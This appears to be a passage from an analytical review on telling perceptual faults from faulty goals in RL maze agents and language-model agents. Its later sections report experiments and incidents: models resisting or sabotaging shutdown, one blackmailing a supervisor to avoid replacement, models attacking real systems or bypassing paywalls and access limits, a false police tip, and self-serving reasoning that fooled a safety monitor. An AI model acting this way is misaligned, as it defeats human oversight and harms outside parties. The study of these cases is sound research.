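This supports Mini and colleagues' method and improves on it. If a maze agent had such channels, researchers could check whether it marked the cheese in the right place while planning a path to the corner. If it did, that would be evidence against a perceptual fault, though the path alone would not show why the agent chose it. The Sokoban agent pursues the target its designers intended, so nobody has yet used these channels to diagnose an agent that pursues the wrong target.

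An agent that receives its goal as a separate input avoids some of the ambiguity about channel 55. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes such an agent in a four-room building. The researchers made the network represent a patch of one room the same way as the goal. The agent often detoured into the patch, even on runs when it also reached the real goal. The researchers had changed how the agent perceived the patch without changing the goal, so this was a perceptual error they had deliberately created.

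Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, come closest to diagnosing individual mistakes. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text version of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The reconstructed maps showed roughly where the player and goal were, but their walls were often wrong.

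On average, 57.9 percent of the model's wrong moves would have been right on its reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues attribute these mistakes to a faulty picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. That explanation is plausible for many of the mistakes, but an inaccurate map will also make some wrong moves look right by chance. Overall, about 87 percent of the model's moves fitted the real grid, compared with 82.5 percent for the reconstructed maps.

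A different mistake looks more like a faulty goal. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key.

Arghal and colleagues had less success with editing than Mini and colleagues. They changed the model's moves only when they replaced activations in every layer at once. The probe could decode a map from a single layer, but this doesn't show that the model used that map to choose its moves.

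*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes the broader objection that very different networks can pursue the same goal, so there may be no common trace of it to find. The researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but could not train a probe to identify the task from a network's weights. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to build a general goal detector, but it matters less for Mini and colleagues, who changed the activity of one network and watched what it did. Their results may apply only to that network, however, since *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that an explanation of one trained agent may fail for another that differs only in its random starting point.

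## Maze agents that choose by colour or by shape

The cheese agents had learned about both an object and a place. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in a maze where the target, a yellow diagonal line, appeared somewhere different each time, so place was no help. They then tested it with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to get there. They reported this as generalization by colour rather than shape.

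Every target in training was both yellow and a line, so the agent had no reason to favour either feature. Choosing the gem counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted lines.

Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents to find out where the preference for colour or shape came from. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* traces much of it to how the agents detected the target, which suggests that much of the fault lay in perception rather than in goals.

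### Objects that vanished from the picture

The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, but the agent receives a copy shrunk to 64 by 64. In a maze 25 squares wide, each square is only two or three pixels across. Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked 100 mazes and found that shrinking made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. When an object was still visible, one to four coloured pixels of it remained. An object that small has almost no shape, so the agent had little besides colour to go by.

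We can estimate how much this affected the original result. Suppose that the two objects vanish independently, and that an agent that can see neither is equally likely to reach either one first. An agent with no preference would go to the gem in the 40 percent of mazes where only the gem was visible, and in half of the 50 percent where both or neither were visible:

0.40 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.65.

That is well below 89 percent, so the agent probably did favour the gem. Now suppose that the agent went to the gem whenever it was visible and never responded to the red line. It would reach the gem first in

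0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.90

of the mazes, which is very close to the observed figure. An agent that preferred the gem but settled for the line when it saw only the line would score 0.85, and 102 trials are too few to rule that out.

The yellow line must often have been invisible during training as well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agent may have learned a way of searching, such as following the left wall. Some of their own agents took an average of 38 steps to reach objects they could not see, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random.

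To fix these problems, they used mazes five squares wide, in which the shapes stayed visible. They also redrew the objects in pure colours, because the original gem and line were slightly different yellows and the red line had a few yellow pixels. Finally, they removed dead ends so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. The first agent they trained in these mazes still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so vanishing objects can't be the whole explanation.

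### What yellow looks like to the agent

The agent receives its picture as three grids of numbers, called channels, which record red, green and blue light on a scale from 0 to 255. The redrawn objects have these values.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Black background | 0 | 0 | 0 |

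An agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and it will earn the same reward in training. The difference appears only when the colours change. On a black background, a red line has the same value in the green channel as its surroundings, so an agent that relies on that channel can't detect the line and will go to the yellow gem instead. It appears to prefer yellow to red, although it has never compared the two colours.

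An agent that relies on the red channel can detect both objects. In that channel, the red line looks exactly like the yellow line from training, while the gem has the wrong shape, so we expect the agent to choose the line. If the line is green instead of red, the predictions are reversed. The same agent could therefore seem to choose by shape when the line is red and by colour when it is green.

### A hundred agents that differed only in their random seed

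Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this by training 100 agents to reach a yellow line in mazes with the game's usual textured backgrounds. The agents differed only in their random seed, which determined the network's starting weights and the mazes it trained on. Each agent faced the same 1,000 new mazes. A competent agent reached an object in about four steps. An agent heading for one object will step on an invisible one about 20 percent of the time, so the researchers treated choosing an object 80 percent of the time as a full preference.

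Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several competent ones had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many of the same agents preferred it to the gem. If they had simply preferred yellow, they should have chosen the gem both times.

The red and green lines gave different results, possibly because the background textures contain unequal amounts of the three colours, which makes some lines easier to detect. With 100 new agents and plain black backgrounds, the two lines gave much more similar results. These agents split roughly evenly when choosing between a red line and a green line, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

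If the channels explain the choices, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also prefer the yellow gem to a red line. They generally did, and the first preference accounted for 56 percent of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). This is good evidence that the channel matters, but it leaves a lot unexplained. One agent, named Agent-8894 after its seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. It could evidently detect the red line, and it may have given more weight to shape than to colour.

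Agents trained on a red line are a bigger problem for the explanation. On a black background, a red line shows up only in the red channel, where a yellow line looks identical to it. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, these agents split roughly evenly, though nearly all should have chosen the line if the explanation were right. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain this.

When the choice was between a red line and a blue or green one, some of these agents chose the red line more than 80 percent of the time. They seem to have been avoiding the other line, because if they had merely failed to detect it, they would have stepped on it by accident more often. The researchers suggest that the agents mistook blue and green lines for walls. Some agents might have avoided yellow lines for the same reason, since yellow lines also contain green light, but nobody has tested this.

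### Rare outliers

Changing the seed occasionally produced an agent unlike the others. To look for such outliers, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three colour channels, so there were more ways to learn the task. Each agent then chose between two objects in 11 different pairings, with 1,000 mazes per pairing.

Agent-439 was the only competent agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An agent that relied on the blue channel would have this preference, because yellow contains no blue, but the researchers did not establish how Agent-439 detected its target. Two other agents did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. The researchers found these agents by searching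 a large set of results for oddities, so finding some is unsurprising. But with 1,000 mazes per choice, a strong preference is unlikely to be due to chance in testing.

In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger also found agents hard to predict when training left the goal ambiguous. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and their choice among these goals was "often inexplicable".

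Ramanauskas and Şimşek asked whether similar outliers exist among large AI models. *PolyPythias* (2025) gives a partial answer for small language models. It adds 45 training runs, nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training went much the same way for most seeds, but a few runs were outliers. The study measured performance, linguistic representations and phases of training, not goals. It could also easily have missed an outlier as rare as Agent-439. If one run in 500 has a given oddity, a set of 50 runs (the 45 new ones and five existing ones) has about a one in ten chance of including it.

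### Training on one object and then another

Brown and Young studied how colour and shape influence an agent's choices when it trains on more than one target. Their objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). They trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which gave 96 more. They analysed the preferences of all 108 agents. For a model that predicts preferences, they also used agents that had trained with a distracting object in the maze, for a total of 298.

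The test objects also included a new colour, green, and two new shapes, the circle and the hollow diamond. This made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and each agent met every pair in 100 mazes. In these tests, a single score per object correctly predicted an agent's choices for 89.73 percent of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties.

Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour did, the opposite of the original result with the gem. Brown and Young attribute this to the type of network, since earlier studies found that image-processing networks of this kind tend to rely on shape. Object size probably matters too. Each object was drawn 16 pixels wide, so its shape was visible, whereas the original gem and line had shrunk to a few pixels.

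Even with clear pictures, agents did not always prefer shape to colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Crosses had the most influence of any feature and black had the least, perhaps because the walls were black too.

Early targets still influenced agents after they had trained on something else. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. When the two targets shared a feature, agents became more attracted to it, and reversing the training order could change their final preferences considerably. The order mattered much less when the targets had nothing in common.

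### Predicting what an agent will choose

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It gives an object the value

v = φ · Sw.

Here φ lists the object's features, and w is a set of ten numbers specific to each agent. S is a table shared by all the agents that determines how much each feature counts and how much learning about one feature affects another. An agent is more likely to reach an object with a higher value.

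The model simulates training by repeatedly adjusting w to make the agent more likely to reach its target, until the target's value levels off. If there is a second target, the adjustments start from the final w from the first, which is how the model accounts for the lasting influence of early targets.

The table S also implies a similarity between any two features. These are some of the fitted values, rounded.

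| | Red | Cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.5 | −0.4 |
| Cross | −0.4 | 8.9 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Diamond | 0.4 | −0.8 |

Suppose an agent trains on a red cross. We calculate how much value an object gains by adding the four entries for its features. A red cross scores 4.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 8.9 = 12.6, a blue cross 7.9 and a red diamond 3.7. If w starts at zero, the blue cross gets 63 percent of the target's value and the red diamond 29 percent, so the model correctly predicts that this agent will favour crosses over red objects.

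The similarities also capture what Brown and Young call feature confusion, where training on one feature changes how much an agent values another. For example, the model predicts that training on a diamond makes circles more attractive, although none of the agents trained on circles. The similarity between a diamond and a circle is 1.3, compared with 3.5 between a diamond and itself. The two shapes probably look rather alike at 16 pixels across.

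The model used only 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents and correctly predicted the preferred object 87.71 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to about 84 percent without feature confusion and 77 percent when the model used only the last stage of training. Ignoring the order of the stages hardly changed accuracy. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowered it to 79 percent.

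Brown and Young trained only one agent on each sequence of targets, so some apparent effects of the sequence could be due to the random seed. They argue that many of their sequences differ only in which colours or shapes they use, which serves much the same purpose as repeating the training. This helps with the averages, but it cannot show how often a particular sequence produces an outlier. They also used only one type of network and one kind of maze.

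### Seeing wrongly or wanting the wrong thing

An agent that relies on the green channel goes to a yellow gem and passes by a red line. We could say that it wants yellow lines, mistakes the gem for one and can't see the red line. We could also say that it wants things that are bright in the green channel and has found one. Philosophers disagree about which of two such descriptions is right for the frog. We know much more about how this agent works, but that may not tell us which description of it is right.

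If the network detects brightness in the green channel and turns it directly into movement towards the bright spot, then training has built a single connection between a pattern and a movement. The agent would have no separate idea of a yellow line that its detector could fail to match, and no separate desire that could be for the wrong thing. "It sees the target wrongly" and "it wants the wrong target" would both describe the same connection, and retraining it would correct both faults.

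Brown and Young's formula has the same ambiguity. An agent's choices depend only on the product of S and w, so they don't justify reading S as how the agent perceives features and w as what it wants. If we double every number in S and halve every number in w, each object keeps its value and the agent behaves as before. An agent drawn to circles after training on diamonds might be mistaking circles for diamonds, or it might have come to like circles.

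The researchers can fit a particular S only by assuming that all the agents share it and looking at how preferences change during training. The assumption is reasonable because the agents have the same type of network. But an S fitted this way describes how learning spreads from one feature to another, which may not match what an agent can tell apart.

Some trials are unambiguous. When shrinking removes the red line from the picture, the network receives no signal from it, so the agent can't have rejected the line. Changing the agent's goal would make no difference, but a sharper picture might. These trials are evidence of a limit on perception and don't show whether the agent prefers colour to shape.

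If a line is invisible only in the green channel, the network still receives it through the red channel. The agent might lose this information early on, or it might keep it but never act on it. Some agents clearly did detect lines unlike their target. Agent-8894 chose a red line over the gem, and other agents must have detected blue and green lines to avoid them. Those that avoided the lines may have mistaken them for walls, which would be a perceptual error, or they may have learned to keep away from those colours.

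In *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024) offer a way to investigate the harder cases. They divide an agent's network into an encoder, which extracts features from the picture, and a decision part, which uses them to choose actions. They then freeze the encoder and retrain the decision part to see how well any agent could do with the same features. The improvement from retraining is the "decision regret", and the remaining shortfall is the "recognition regret".

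In their worked example, a perfect agent earns 4.263. An agent whose encoder sometimes misreads the picture can earn at most 3.992, and if its decision part also makes mistakes, it earns 3.680. The recognition regret is 4.263 − 3.992 = 0.271, and the decision regret is 3.992 − 3.680 = 0.312. The researchers also tested the method on maze agents and agents that played the video game Pong. When they forced agents to act at random some of the time, nearly all the regret was decision regret, as it should have been.

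Nobody has yet tried this on the agents that chose between lines and gems. Researchers could freeze the encoder of an agent that ignores red lines, then train a new decision part with rewards for reaching lines of any colour. If the new part still could not find red lines, the encoder must have discarded them, and the fault would be in recognition. If it soon learned to find them, the encoder must have kept the information. That would rule out a fault in the encoder, but it would not show that the original agent had recognised the line and preferred the gem. The original decision part may never have learned to use that information, and we could describe that too as either not seeing the line or not wanting it.

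## Language-model agents that override an instruction

A language model learns about its task mostly through words, which it can misread. A model that acts against an instruction may have misunderstood what the user wanted or what situation it was in, or it may have understood both and given something else more weight. To investigate, researchers can rewrite the instruction and see how the model's behavior changes. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, although this is not always a reliable guide to why they act.

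Researchers have studied this most closely in models that prevented a shutdown so that they could finish a task.

### Thirteen models and a shutdown notice

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, tested thirteen language models in more than 100,000 trials. In the set-up, which Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, each model had to solve a list of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next request would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. Several models, including xAI's Grok 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes actively interfered with the shutdown mechanism to do so.

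The models varied widely in how often they resisted shutdown. Grok 4, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of trials when the user had not asked them to allow it. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. They were also not overriding an instruction, since nobody had told them to accept shutdown.

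The trials in which the user's message told the models to allow shutdown are more informative. Resistance fell to 2 percent in o3 and 0 percent in GPT-5, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when the message told it to accept shutdown even if this interfered with its task. Its resistance fell to 2 percent only when the user said that allowing shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

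Schlatter and colleagues also found that the models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that a developer supplies before a conversation starts. Developers generally train models to give it more authority, so putting the instruction there should have made the models more likely to obey. The highest rate of resistance under an explicit instruction not to interfere was 97 percent, well above Grok 4's 72 percent, so it probably comes from trials that used the system prompt.

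Thorstad argues that the problem lies largely with one of thirteen models. This is fair for instructions in the user's message, but it understates the effect of the system prompt. All the models named here are from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### What Gemini wrote before it acted

After the first reports of shutdown resistance, Google DeepMind's interpretability team built its own version of the experiment in 2025 and read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning. The team measured compliance more strictly than Schlatter and colleagues did. After the shutdown notice, any action other than immediately requesting the next problem counted as a failure, even a harmless one such as handing in the answers early. The table shows the results of 1,000 runs of each version.

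| What the user told Gemini | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may appear, and you must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown comes before everything else, and you should keep requesting problems | 100% |
| The same, and you will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Shut down, in a message sent only after Gemini had submitted its answers | 100% |

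The last three versions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, in 500-run tests. (Even 1,000 runs without a failure leave room for a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent.)

Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish its main task or at least save its progress. The team concluded that Gemini took the maths to be the priority and was unsure how the shutdown instruction fitted in.

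Gemini's reasoning also often raised the possibility that the notice was part of the challenge and that getting past it was the real puzzle. This is a different misreading, because a model can treat a shutdown as real and still put the maths first. The idea appeared in 33 percent of failures when the user had not asked Gemini in advance to accept shutdown, and in 89 percent when the user had. In 1,000 runs of each kind, that is roughly 307 of 930 failures and 142 of 160. The advance request therefore removed nearly all the failures without this idea (from about 623 to 18), but only about half of those with it. These figures rely on Gemini's classification of its own reasoning, and people checked a sample of the classifications.

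### Was the instruction unclear?

The DeepMind team attributed Gemini's behavior to unclear instructions rather than a drive to survive. Critics replied that the original wording was clear enough, since someone taking a quiz who has been told to give up their pen if anyone reaches for it would not normally hide the pen. A team member answered that Gemini was more like an escape-room player who is about to pick up a key when a voice announces that taking it will end the game early. The player would reasonably suspect that the voice is part of the game.

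Grok 4's results are harder to explain by unclear instructions. Telling it to accept shutdown even if that meant not finishing its task should have resolved any confusion about priorities, but its resistance fell by only five percentage points. The wording that did work was also much more emphatic. Grok 4 might have mistaken the notice for a puzzle, as Gemini often did, but we can't determine that from its rates of resistance.

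The DeepMind team tested Schlatter and colleagues' clarified wordings in its own set-up and found them less effective than the team's wording. One reason may be that the team's wording also explained how to comply. Gemini had sometimes done nothing after the notice because it treated doing nothing as the way to accept shutdown, which counted as a failure under the strict measure. Some of the rise from 84 to 100 percent may therefore have come from correcting that mistake rather than from settling which instruction took priority.

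Some critics think the argument over wording overlooks the main problem. A system doesn't need to value its survival to resist shutdown, because almost any task is easier to finish if nobody switches the system off. This is an example of what AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence, where very different goals can make the same intermediate step useful. On this view, Gemini's reasoning about its maths problems shows this worrying pattern, and a clear instruction only outweighed it. The same instruction would not stop a model from using other unwanted means that its designers hadn't mentioned.

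The team agrees that its wording is not a general solution. It sees the experiment as evidence that unclear instructions could cause accidents, not that models have their own agendas. One member distinguishes a goal a user gives a model in one conversation from a goal the model carries into every conversation. Users may be able to control the first kind by saying what takes precedence over it, but not the second. The critics answer that a model could work out in each new task that avoiding shutdown would help. Both sides therefore accept that the models resisted shutdown in order to complete the task. They disagree about how dangerous that is and whether instructions will keep it under control as models become more capable.

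### What clearer wording can show

Gemini's compliance after it had finished the maths is good evidence against a strong drive to survive. A model with such a drive should have resisted then too, especially when it was about to be wiped and replaced. Gemini could still have a weak drive that the instruction outweighed. The result also doesn't show whether Gemini had misjudged the user's priorities or cared too much about finishing, because in either case it had no reason to resist once the task was done.

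Models sometimes resist shutdown even when it does not conflict with an assigned goal. Thorstad describes an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In another version, the models had no assigned goal, and the emails said their replacement had the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, which looks like a faulty goal, while others doubted that the replacement shared their priorities, which could have been a mistaken belief.

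Making an instruction clearer also tends to make it more forceful, so the clarity test cannot always show whether a model had misunderstood the original. Suppose one model's goal is to do whatever the user wants, and it accepts shutdown if it assigns a probability above 0.5 to the user putting shutdown first. A second model correctly identifies what the user wants but assigns a value of 1 to finishing the task, and it obeys only if the instruction carries more weight than that. A mild instruction might produce a probability of 0.4 in the first model and a weight of 0.8 in the second, so both resist. An emphatic one might raise these figures to 0.95 and 1.5, so both comply, even though only the first model had misread the user's priorities.

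With the thirsty agents, the experimenter had to provide evidence about the water without changing the shine. Here, a researcher would need to provide information about what the user wants without giving a stronger command. For example, the researcher could keep the mild instruction and add that the user already has the answers to the maths problems. A model that had misjudged the user's priorities should accept shutdown, whereas one that valued finishing for its own sake should carry on.

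Researchers could also show the original instructions to a fresh copy of the model that has no task to finish, and ask which instruction comes first. If the copy says that shutdown does, the wording was clear enough for the model to understand, and we would need another explanation for its resistance. This test could mislead if the model reads the same words differently while it is working. (Researchers have also changed models' beliefs by further training, instead of by rewriting the prompt.)

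If a model resists shutdown even when the instruction is clearly worded, that is evidence that it has not simply misunderstood the user's priorities, but it may have misunderstood something else. It could know that the user ranks shutdown first and still suspect that the exercise is a puzzle. Thorstad adds that Schlatter and colleagues studied only one task, in which resisting shutdown caused no significant harm. Their results are therefore weak evidence of whether a model would resist if it could see that continuing would be catastrophic.

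### How far to trust written reasoning

Anthropic withdrew a claim about its models' beliefs in September 2026. During cybersecurity exercises, Claude models had attacked real systems belonging to outside organisations. According to the exercise instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. In July, the company reported that Claude seemed to have attacked the systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic based that conclusion on Claude's written reasoning, in which Claude regularly described the internet as simulated. The company later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

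The company later reran its models from various points in the incidents, editing the evidence they saw. One model, Claude Mythos 5, was more likely to acknowledge possible real-world harm when given clearer evidence of a real network, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It also sometimes responded to signs of a real network by noting that its next step would work whether or not the network was real.

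If Mythos 5 was weighing harm against success, these results suggest that both its beliefs and its priorities mattered. Suppose it carried on while believing there was a 30 percent chance that the systems were real. It must then have given the harm less than about 3.3 times (1/0.3) the weight of finishing the exercise. It must also have given the harm more weight than finishing, since it stopped when it was sure the systems were real. So an inaccurate belief would help explain the attack, but so would a willingness to take a large risk of harming someone.

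Anthropic also showed each result from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely than Mythos 5 had been during the incident to read the results as signs of a real system. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified what it was doing. If that is right, the faulty belief came partly from the goal, and correcting it might lead the model to adopt another convenient belief. An analysis of the network's activations also gave weak evidence that some of the model's statements expressed more confidence than its internal state supported or were inconsistent with that state.

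Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised this, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often, which is fairly good evidence that it had mistakenly believed it had permission. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped as soon as it realised its mistake. That would fit a mistaken belief very well, but in most reruns the model continued the attack.

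Gemini's written reasoning described the shutdown notice as a possible puzzle. This interpretation may also have been biased, since it allowed the model to carry on with the maths. The DeepMind team used the reasoning to form an explanation, then changed the instructions to test it. This is a better use of such evidence than quoting it as proof of why the model acted.

Written reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or severe recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

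### Working around restrictions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less serious cases. Claude models ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used URL-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool. One also submitted a sensitive form that it should not have. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of these actions to "persistence", in which Claude, instead of stopping, works around a restriction that prevents it from completing a task.

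For example, Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database "without paying the fee" while helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, so it exploited a flaw in the university's server. Both models ran into the restriction before they got around it, so they had not simply failed to notice it.

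Anthropic's explanation therefore suggests that the fault lay in what the models gave weight to rather than in a mistaken belief about the situation. But a model can detect a barrier without realising that someone put it there to keep the model out. Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake when it assumed that any target it could reach was part of the exercise. Anthropic could rerun these cases with a plain notice that the restriction is deliberate and applies to the model. A model that had mistaken the restriction for a technical fault should then stop or ask for permission.

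Of these cases, the false police tip comes closest to a mistaken belief. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. It reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia with a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

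Anthropic thinks that Haiku was only producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. It may have misread its situation and treated a live form as a place to practise, or it may have known the form was real and given no thought to who would read it. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out forms in general. Haiku left the name and contact fields blank, so it did not break the rule about personal data. Unlike a model that resists shutdown after being told to allow it, Haiku did not clearly override an explicit instruction.

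It is also unclear how common these actions are. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents or transcripts reviewed, or the share of runs affected. The company is still searching its records and says its view of these cases may change. To investigate the police tip, Anthropic could repeat the task on a copy of the page with a note that detectives read every submission. If Haiku then stopped submitting tips, it had probably either not understood the form's purpose or not considered it before reading the note. If it kept submitting them, misunderstanding would be a much less likely explanation.

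## The diagnostic tests compared

The proposed rerun of the police tip, like the test with the two thirsty agents, would give the agent a fact it may have lacked. In the nine cases, researchers have also checked whether an agent is pursuing anything, separated cues that normally occur together, measured how well the agent tells true targets from false ones, looked for the target inside it, and changed what it believes.

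Hadshar wrote in 2023 that examples of goal misgeneralization were "sparse, open to interpretation". One reason they are hard to interpret is that researchers have usually run only a few of these tests on any one agent. A blank in the table means none of the studies discussed so far ran that test, though others may have. The last row combines results from several language models.

| Case | Is it pursuing something? | Cues separated | Discrimination measured | Missing information supplied | Looked inside | Beliefs changed |
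|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle hatchlings | Held a course in the dark | Brightness outweighed colour | | Tall silhouette beat the lamp | | |
| Water insects | Flew back to the plastic | Polarization, not darkness | | One dragonfly laid only in wet trays | | |
| Circling insects | Near the lamp, a reflex | Light from above or below | | Hoverflies also used their legs | | |
| Toad predators | | | Some untrained lizards refused toad | Sickness put many off toads | | |
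| Frogs and pellets | | In nerve recordings only | | | Nerve responds to small dark moving things | |
| Coin agent | | Ran past moved coins | Hiding the coin changed little | | Coin feature early, no clear sign later | |
| Cheese agent | Left its usual route for cheese | Cheese and corner both count | | | Registers distant cheese | Edits redirected the mouse |
| Colour-or-shape agents | Chose consistently | Varied between agents | Depended on the colour channel | Clearer picture, same choice in one agent | | |
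| Language models | Accepted shutdown once finished | | Fresh copies spotted real systems | Mixed results | Weak signs of overstated beliefs | Sided with the grader |

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone is compatible with any goal, so every behavioural test relies on an assumption about how an agent turns goals into actions. The tests differ in how safe their assumptions are.

### Checking for a target and separating the cues

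The first check is whether the agent is pursuing anything. The netted mayflies that flew back to the plastic probably were pursuing it, while insects circling a lamp mostly aren't pursuing the lamp. Consistent choices are weaker evidence of pursuit than they seem, because a fixed rule also gives the same result every time. A more demanding check is to lower the target's value to the agent, as psychologists did with the rats' food, and see whether its behavior changes.

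Separating the cues shows which feature an agent follows, but usually not why. If the agent follows the cue only when it needs what the cue indicates, as mayflies do with polarized light, the result favours a perceptual fault, although the agent could also like the cue itself only at those times. Following the cue while the real target is in plain view suggests a faulty goal, provided the agent can detect the target.

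That condition is easy to overlook because experimenters see the scene differently from the agent. Any maze agent that relied on the green channel could not detect a red line, even though testing it with a red line and a yellow gem looked like a fair way to separate shape from colour.

### Can the agent tell true targets from false ones?

Psychologists measure discrimination with signal detection theory. It assumes that each object produces an internal signal that varies from one occasion to the next. True targets produce a stronger signal on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the agent approaches whenever the signal exceeds a threshold. *Hits* are the share of true targets it approaches, and *false alarms* are the share of false ones. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The agent's sensitivity is

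d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms),

which is the distance between the two average signals. Its criterion, the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, is

c = −0.5 × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)].

A negative criterion means that the agent approaches readily.

Suppose one agent approaches 90 percent of true targets and 80 percent of false ones. Its d′ is 1.282 − 0.842 = 0.44, so it barely tells them apart. Another approaches 99 percent of true targets and 60 percent of false ones. Its d′ is 2.326 − 0.253 = 2.07 and its criterion is about −1.29, so it tells them apart well but still approaches many false targets. If each agent saw a true and a false target side by side and went to the one with the stronger signal, the first agent would choose correctly about 62 percent of the time and the second about 93 percent.

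The second agent's threshold doesn't by itself show that its goal is faulty, because a threshold depends on both how common the agent expects true targets to be and how bad it considers each kind of error. If both kinds of error are equally bad, this threshold is the best possible one where true targets outnumber false ones by about 14.5 to 1. An agent from such an environment would go wrong once false targets became common because its expectation was outdated. The same threshold is also the best one if the two kinds of target are equally common but missing a true one is 14.5 times as bad as approaching a false one.

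*Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* applies this reasoning to animals that meet unfamiliar predators. Prey should flee readily if, in their evolutionary past, overlooking a predator did them much more harm than running from a harmless animal. In new conditions, fleeing readily can be right or wrong even if the animal's eyesight has not changed.

Faulty perception can even cause a shifted criterion, as Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015) show in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*. They simulated people judging whether lines were long or short in the Müller-Lyer illusion, where outward-pointing tails make a line look longer. The lines measured 5 and 7 centimetres, the threshold for "long" was 6, and the perceived lengths had a standard deviation of 1.2. Suppose the tails make every line look 0.8 centimetres longer. The average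 perceived lengths rise to 5.8 and 7.8 but stay 2 centimetres apart, so d′ is still 2 / 1.2 = 1.67. The criterion falls from 0 to −0.67, as it would if people saw the lines correctly but lowered their threshold to 5.2 centimetres. If every dark surface looked a little more like water to an animal, it would likewise have a shifted criterion and a normal d′.

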